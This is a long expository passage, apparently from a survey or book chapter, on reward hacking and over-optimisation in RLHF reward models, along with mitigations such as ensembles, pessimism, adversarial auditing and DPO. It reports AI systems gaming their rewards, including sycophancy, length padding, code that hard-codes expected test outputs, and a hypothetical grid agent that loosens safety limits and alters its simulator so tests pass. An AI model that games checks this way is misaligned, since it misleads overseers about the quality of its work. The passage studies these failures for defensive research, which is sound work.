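A developer could avoid these questions if some proxy were safe to optimise by any method and to any extent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies whether such proxies exist. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward. The definition applies to any mismatch between the two rewards, whether it comes from estimation, aggregation or mistaken approval.

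Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a point only for the attic. This proxy is hackable because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy instead gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another set that the owner prefers.

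The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy score of 1.2, which is higher than the score of 1 for always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. But the owner gets 1.2 clean rooms on average instead of 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can vary their probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. The argument is simplest for policies that pick a plan at random and stick to it. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst policy. For any other policy, some mixture of the two earns the same true reward, and some mixture earns the same proxy reward. If these mixtures had different proportions, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy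 on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Each policy therefore matches the same mixture on both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

The result also holds if the developer considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward. But if the developer considers only a finite list of sufficiently different policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so in practice any learned reward with errors is likely to be hackable in this sense.

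That rules out a guarantee over all policies, but it doesn't show that optimising the reward does much harm. Suppose a reward model's score is always within 0.1 of an answer's true reward. The model can easily rank two similar policies wrongly, so it is hackable. But the policy with the highest proxy reward has a true reward at most 0.2 below the best possible, since the score can overrate the chosen policy by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1. A hackable reward can be very useful if its errors are small on all the answers the policy produces during optimisation. Real reward models lack such a bound for unfamiliar answers, so it matters how far optimisation moves the policy.

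Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts policies that training on the proxy is unlikely to find, such as a dishwashing robot that earns a low proxy reward but a very high true reward by solving climate change. They also write that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, and they recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before release. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a reward is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy will be good or bad.

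*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to a developer's concerns. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, a model whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's is over-optimised but has not hacked the reward.

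### How a good direction can become a bad one

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to explain how quality can first rise and then fall during training, which Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't describe. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

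The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. Suppose it is 60 degrees. Inside the solid, moving one unit in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. Eventually the path reaches a side, for example because the policy has stopped taking some action and can't take it less often. The path then continues along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is 60 degrees from the proxy's and 120 degrees from the true reward's, each further unit raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

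In this account, quality falls because the policy has used up the ways of raising the proxy reward that also raised the true reward, even though the mismatch between the two doesn't grow during training. The decline can therefore happen without heavy tails or a reward model that extrapolates badly, although either could make it worse.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They made proxies by blending each true reward with a random one. Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of experiments, and this was more likely when the angle was large. The exact percentage is a poor guide to language models, whose reward errors aren't random blends, but the experiments show that over-optimisation is common, though not inevitable.

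They also derived a stopping rule for developers who know an upper limit θ on the angle. It stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the proxy's overall magnitude. Beyond that point, some true reward consistent with the limit would start to fall. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but because it guards against the worst case, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's limit on the angle is wrong. The method also requires estimates of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which Karwowski and colleagues note may be noisy and take a lot of resources to produce.

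### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the opposite extreme, an agent that can find the policy with the highest proxy reward. Their results concern rewards that depend on outcomes, however the developer specified them. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and modify the simulator so that the tests still pass, risking a major blackout.

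They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is an untrained robot acting without information, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but mostly harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward, which might rearrange the world into something of almost no value to people.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor is large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to identify many acceptable ones.

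As an illustration, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and the level for an arbitrary reward, including the theorem's allowance for variation, is 0.001, the first factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with probability above one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 million bits. One comparison supplies at most 1 bit, and InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain at most about 1.2 million comparisons. The shortfall isn't decisive, because a reward model also starts with knowledge of human preferences from its pre-training on text. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger, since a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes to describe.

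The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether a similar one is. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The independence assumption is very strong, since reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be huge if similar outcomes were about equally attainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the theorem doesn't yet show what a well-trained reward model could do.

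They also proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation that does better than acting without information, however little information the designer can supply. They limit optimisation with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. But the proof doesn't show how to find the right strength, so in practice developers still have to find it by measurement.

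### One number for people who disagree

Even a perfectly estimated score can misrepresent the raters. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines, and the possible answers are simple, moderately detailed and technical. Sixty percent of the raters are beginners, who prefer the simple answer, then the moderate one, then the technical one. The other forty percent know some biology and prefer the moderate answer, then the technical one, then the simple one. Nobody records which group a rater belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context.

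If raters compare every pair equally often and there is enough data to remove random variation, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the moderate answer a score of 1.55, the simple answer 1.24 and the technical answer 0. The table compares the raters' choices with the fitted predictions.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple against moderate | 60% | 42% |
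| Simple against technical | 60% | 78% |
| Moderate against technical | 100% | 82% |

The simple answer beats both alternatives in direct comparisons, yet the moderate answer gets the highest score. When training minimises the loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The scores therefore rank answers by their average win rate, which is 70% for the moderate answer, 60% for the simple one and 20% for the technical one. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

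The moderate answer is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose to resolve disagreements by Borda count, and the result depends on which answers are in the data. Without the technical answer, which no one ranks first, the simple answer would score higher than the moderate one. Optimisation also turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy writes the moderate answer about 21 times as often as the simple one.

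Some disagreements can't be represented on a single scale. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

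Collecting more of the same comparisons solves neither problem, but collecting different information can help. If the prompt says whether the reader is a beginner, a reward model that still outputs a single number can score the simple answer higher for beginners and the moderate answer higher for everyone else. The vaccine data lacked information that would justify different answers for different people.

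The same loss occurs when one person cares about several things. An answer can be more helpful but less cautious than another, and a single score fixes how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* observes that human feedback, AI feedback and programmatic checks all end in an evaluator that outputs one number. Reinforcement learning needs that number to determine whether an answer should become more or less probable. Replacing the reward model may make the trade-offs easier to see or change, but it doesn't avoid them. A developer who uses a list of written criteria instead must still weight and combine them, and a test suite gives the same reward to every program that passes, however else the programs differ.

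### Approval and the goal

The remaining problem would exist even with one rater, one value and a perfect fit. Comparisons record which answer a person approved of after reading it. If the person couldn't tell that an answer was wrong, the comparison rewards it, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Later studies of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, provide evidence that this also happens with text.

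Suppose raters judge answers on a subject they can't check. They approve of 90% of confident answers, right or wrong, and 80% of correct answers that admit some doubt. A reward model that has learned these rates exactly will score confident answers higher, and training on its scores will make the policy sound confident even when it is likely to be wrong.

Such failures are also hard to notice. A developer who asks new raters to evaluate the trained policy will see approval rise, because the evaluation has the same weakness as the training data. To find the problem, the developer needs a judge with more knowledge or time than the raters, or a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is, such as running a program or comparing a result with a known solution.

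## Researchers try to repair the reward model (2023–2026)

The best argument for keeping reward models is that their errors only need to be small on the answers the policy generates during training, which makes over-optimisation an engineering problem. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tried to reduce these errors, steer policies away from answers with doubtful scores, and catch exploits during training.

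### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will probably get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. They took the mean, the minimum, or a mean with a penalty for disagreement:

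mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_k)

The mean protects least, because one very high score can still raise it a lot. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. In the third rule, λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and proxies that mostly had 44 million. They trained the five models in each ensemble on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

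With best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), even with noisy labels. The mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality.

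Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pre-trained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

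Reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero point for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

They then used the largest models to select summaries by best-of-n, and had a bigger reward model compare the selected summaries with the original policy's. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pre-training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pre-trained separately. Separate pre-training makes the errors more varied, but it takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less, in which one network has three output layers. This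 also reduced over-optimisation, although the three layers share the same pre-training.

Ensembles don't help with mistakes that all their members make. Suppose three reward models each add about 2 points for length, and the first also badly overrates an off-topic answer. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with variance penalty |
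|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Correct but padded | 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the concise one, and both cautious rules correct this. But the padded answer ranks first under every rule. The models give it similar scores, so a developer who relied on differing scores as a warning would think its score was reliable.

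Eisenstein and colleagues found the same thing in practice. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in their assistant data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The researchers suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but that their members may all extrapolate wrongly in the same way far from that data.

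### Retraining on fresh comparisons

A developer can train the reward model on those unfamiliar answers by collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a policy against it.

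In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances if each round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, though it took more compute with every round. For most methods the gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

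Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse than starting again. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. A better reward model can only reinforce good answers that the policy still sometimes writes.

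Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining also predicts shrinking gains, but it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy with unchanged coefficients. The experiments show that this assumption can fail badly.

These experiments used a gold model as the judge. When the judges are human, retraining can't correct a mistake that they repeat in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

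### Pessimism and bounded rewards

Another approach, pessimism, leaves the reward model's errors in place but reduces the policy's incentive to exploit them. It optimises the policy against a cautious estimate of quality, which is lower where the score is uncertain. One such estimate is the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. A developer with only one reward model can instead trust its scores less on answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

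A short calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most

ε · √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]

Here E_ref is an average over the reference policy's answers, and π/π_ref is the new policy's probability of writing an answer divided by the reference policy's. For best-of-n, if answers rarely repeat, the quantity under the root is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The error is therefore at most about 10ε for 200 samples and 100ε for 20,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest score rises only from about 2.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean over the same range. These error limits are worst cases, but they grow much faster than the apparent gain.

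*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this kind of selection in terms of coverage, roughly how likely the starting policy is to produce good answers. It shows that best-of-n can be suboptimal and proposes an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that is optimal within the paper's framework. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes a related proof that a decline in quality is often inevitable under strong selection, and an algorithm that finds where the decline begins. A rule that is too pessimistic also rejects good but unusual answers, and Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum can reduce performance for this reason.

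Reward shaping changes the score before the policy trains on it. The simplest version, clipping, replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smoother version, which compares an answer with M reference answers to the same prompt:

reward = average over m of sigmoid(r(answer) − r(reference m))

This reward is the average probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer. It can't exceed 1. With one reference, improving an answer from 0 to 2 points above the reference raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, but improving it from 5 to 10 points above raises the reward only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The bound also removes the danger of rare, enormous scores that Kwa and colleagues identified.

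But the formula preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. Best-of-n would still select the same answer, and a padded answer that outscored a concise one would still receive a higher reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* adds that each extra shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Searching for exploits during training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a second network to separate good answers from exploits with the same score, which bounding the reward can't do. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The second network, a small one called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for evading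 the Auditor, which keeps learning from the Hacker's new answers.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the researchers look for answers that score well above the one people preferred and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The usual direction runs from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer that scores 4 keeps 3.24 points if A is 0.9, but only 0.16 if A is 0.2.

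Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three models and three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, excessive length, and code that passes its tests without solving the task, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Code that games tests | Code that passes held-out tests |
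|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

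Auditing removed most of the added sycophancy and length while keeping nearly all the gain in helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's answers, which suggests that the activations contain information about exploits that is missing from the final score. But the policy still gamed tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

The Auditor also makes mistakes, with error rates between 4% and 9% among high-scoring answers. In another test, it rated a genuine answer above an exploit only about 82% of the time on average, which is too low to fit those error rates unless the second set of answers was harder to judge. An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code gaming was often little better than chance. A developer therefore can't assume it will catch a new kind of exploit.

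The Auditor stays fixed during the second stage. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because it was trained against a Hacker optimised to evade it. But its output is now part of the reward, so stronger optimisation could exploit its errors too. The researchers acknowledge that the method may also miss failures caused by the preference data.

### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually start with a benchmark when they want to check whether a repair has worked or choose a reward model. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model scores a chosen answer above a rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder and uses new human prompts, whereas most benchmarks reuse prompts from other evaluations. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties.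 Each case has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, except in the ties subset.

A reward model passes such a case if it scores the chosen answer highest of the four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that ranked each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 73% of cases. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark, and the format may explain part of that drop.

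Malik and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with performance in later use. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

One reason is that benchmark answers come from other models, so a reward model may rank them well and still rank the policy's own answers badly. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers a policy is likely to write.

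The effect is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable parameter for each answer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training changes the parameter for answer y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose the policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the good answer's parameter rises by 0.25 units. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the parameter rises by only 0.005, although the ranking is still perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that, for language models in general, the minimum time to raise the average reward by a given amount grows as (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer.

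To test this, they took a strong reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked every answer identically but gave them more similar scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and put all the scores on the same scale. The perfectly accurate copy had a variance of 0.111. One of the ordinary models had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly. The perfectly accurate copy raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did in reinforcement learning with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. One of the ordinary models worked better than the ground truth in the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts).

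This result concerns speed in short training runs. When training continued, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the ordinary models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate models usually reached a given ground-truth reward while staying closer to the starting policy. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

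High reward variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the ground-truth reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so no single benchmark ranking can identify the best one for every developer. Bounding rewards can also make their variance too low. Once most of a policy's answers score far above the references, those answers all earn nearly 1, and the policy has little to learn from.

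The repairs let a developer optimise further before quality falls, and some provide a warning sign. When Coste and colleagues optimised the mean of an ensemble trained on noisy labels, disagreement among its members rose about 2.5-fold during training. A developer could monitor that disagreement, but it does not reveal mistakes that the members share. None of these methods produces a score that a developer can safely maximise without limit.

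## Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model (2023–2025)

A developer can also train a model without maximising a separate score. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a loss as simple as the one that fits a reward model. They wanted to avoid the computation and instability of reinforcement learning, not to prevent over-optimisation, but DPO also removes the separate reward model whose errors had caused that problem.

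### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the known formula for the policy that best trades off a reward r against the KL penalty. Written in full, it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y to the prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible answers to compute this sum, so RLHF approaches the best policy by sampling answers and making many small updates.

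Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Anyone who has the best policy can therefore recover the reward from it, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. Writing Δ(y) for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training, the predicted preference is

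P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β·Δ(A) − β·Δ(B))

A language model can compute everything on the right-hand side, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training the policy then uses the same loss as training a reward model, with β·Δ(y) in place of the score:

loss = −log sigmoid(β·Δ(preferred) − β·Δ(rejected))

Rafailov and colleagues call β·Δ(y) the implicit reward. They proved, under mild assumptions, that any reward can be put in this form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding this amount changes neither the preferences the reward predicts nor its best policy, so using this form does not limit which preferences the method can represent.

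On a single pair, a small update widens the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, though it doesn't always raise the preferred answer's own probability. The size of the update depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. At the start, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight on a pair is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 points lower. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

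DPO needs no separate reward network, no value model and no sampling during training. A developer keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference, where PPO needs four. DPO still uses comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the coefficient β, and it still learns a reward from limited data, but that reward is now part of the policy. Because it learns from comparisons, DPO still merges the views of raters who disagree and teaches the policy to write wrong answers that raters approve of.

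In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The method assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers that people compared, but developers often reuse public comparisons of other models' answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference policy resembles whatever wrote them.

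### Both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the change in the preferred answer's log probability and the change in the rejected answer's. Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then lowers the preferred answer's log probability by 5 nats and the rejected answer's by 25, the difference is 20 nats, which β scales down to 2. The loss falls to −log sigmoid(2), or 0.13, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than it was (e⁵ ≈ 148). Raising the preferred answer's log probability by 10 nats and lowering the rejected answer's by 10 would have given the same loss.

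Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, any probability these two lose must go to other answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three answers. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always writes A. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not produce the policy that writes C, because writing an answer that the reference never writes makes the divergence infinite. The contrast is less sharp with a real language model, which gives every answer some probability, but reinforcement learning would still sample C, score it and apply the penalty, while DPO's loss contains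 no term for C.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. The average log probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. They consider this benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets. Razin and colleagues removed all three complications by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with the statement in each prompt.

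The preferred token lost at least 21 percentage points of probability in every setting. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but the gains went mostly to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Tokens with the opposite meaning tended to gain when the two training answers meant nearly the same thing.

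The reason lies in how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies each token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. Training on a pair moves the text's vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens' vectors are similar, most of this movement cancels, leaving the difference between them, which may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

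As a small example, suppose each word's vector has one number for disagreement and one for emphasis, as in the table. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Moving in that direction mainly reduces emphasis, but it also reduces disagreement, because "Never" expresses slightly more disagreement than "No". The table shows the result of moving 5 units if the words' own vectors stay the same.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
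|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 60% | 19% |
| Never | (1.2, 1) | −6.2 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1.0 | 35% | 81% |

With β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, and the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts which comparisons cause the problem. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the preferred answer to get H⁺, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H⁻. The score is

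CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

They trained three models on sets of 512 comparisons from different parts of the CHES ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. In high-scoring comparisons, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

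The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, sampled two answers from each model to every unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. DPO on these comparisons was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

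Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) made refusals more common than before training, instead of less common. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the probability of preferred answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. A developer can therefore avoid this failure, provided that someone checks the trained model's answers as well as its loss. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and similar methods have often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

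### The same rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether removing the separate reward model also removes over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods compute the same margin,

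m = β·Δ(preferred) − β·Δ(rejected)

but they apply different losses to it.

| Method | Loss | At m = 0 | At m = 1 | At m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigmoid(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, though by less and less. SLiC's loss stops falling at a margin of 1, and IPO's rises beyond it. The paper that introduced IPO argued that DPO's KL constraint becomes ineffective because its loss never stops falling.

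For each method and model size, Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of β and trained for one pass through the data. GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. Many of the policies with a small β performed best after only a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued.

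The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar trends with a Gemma 2 model and with a dataset of assistant dialogues. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the results support the general rise and fall in win rate more strongly than the exact formula.

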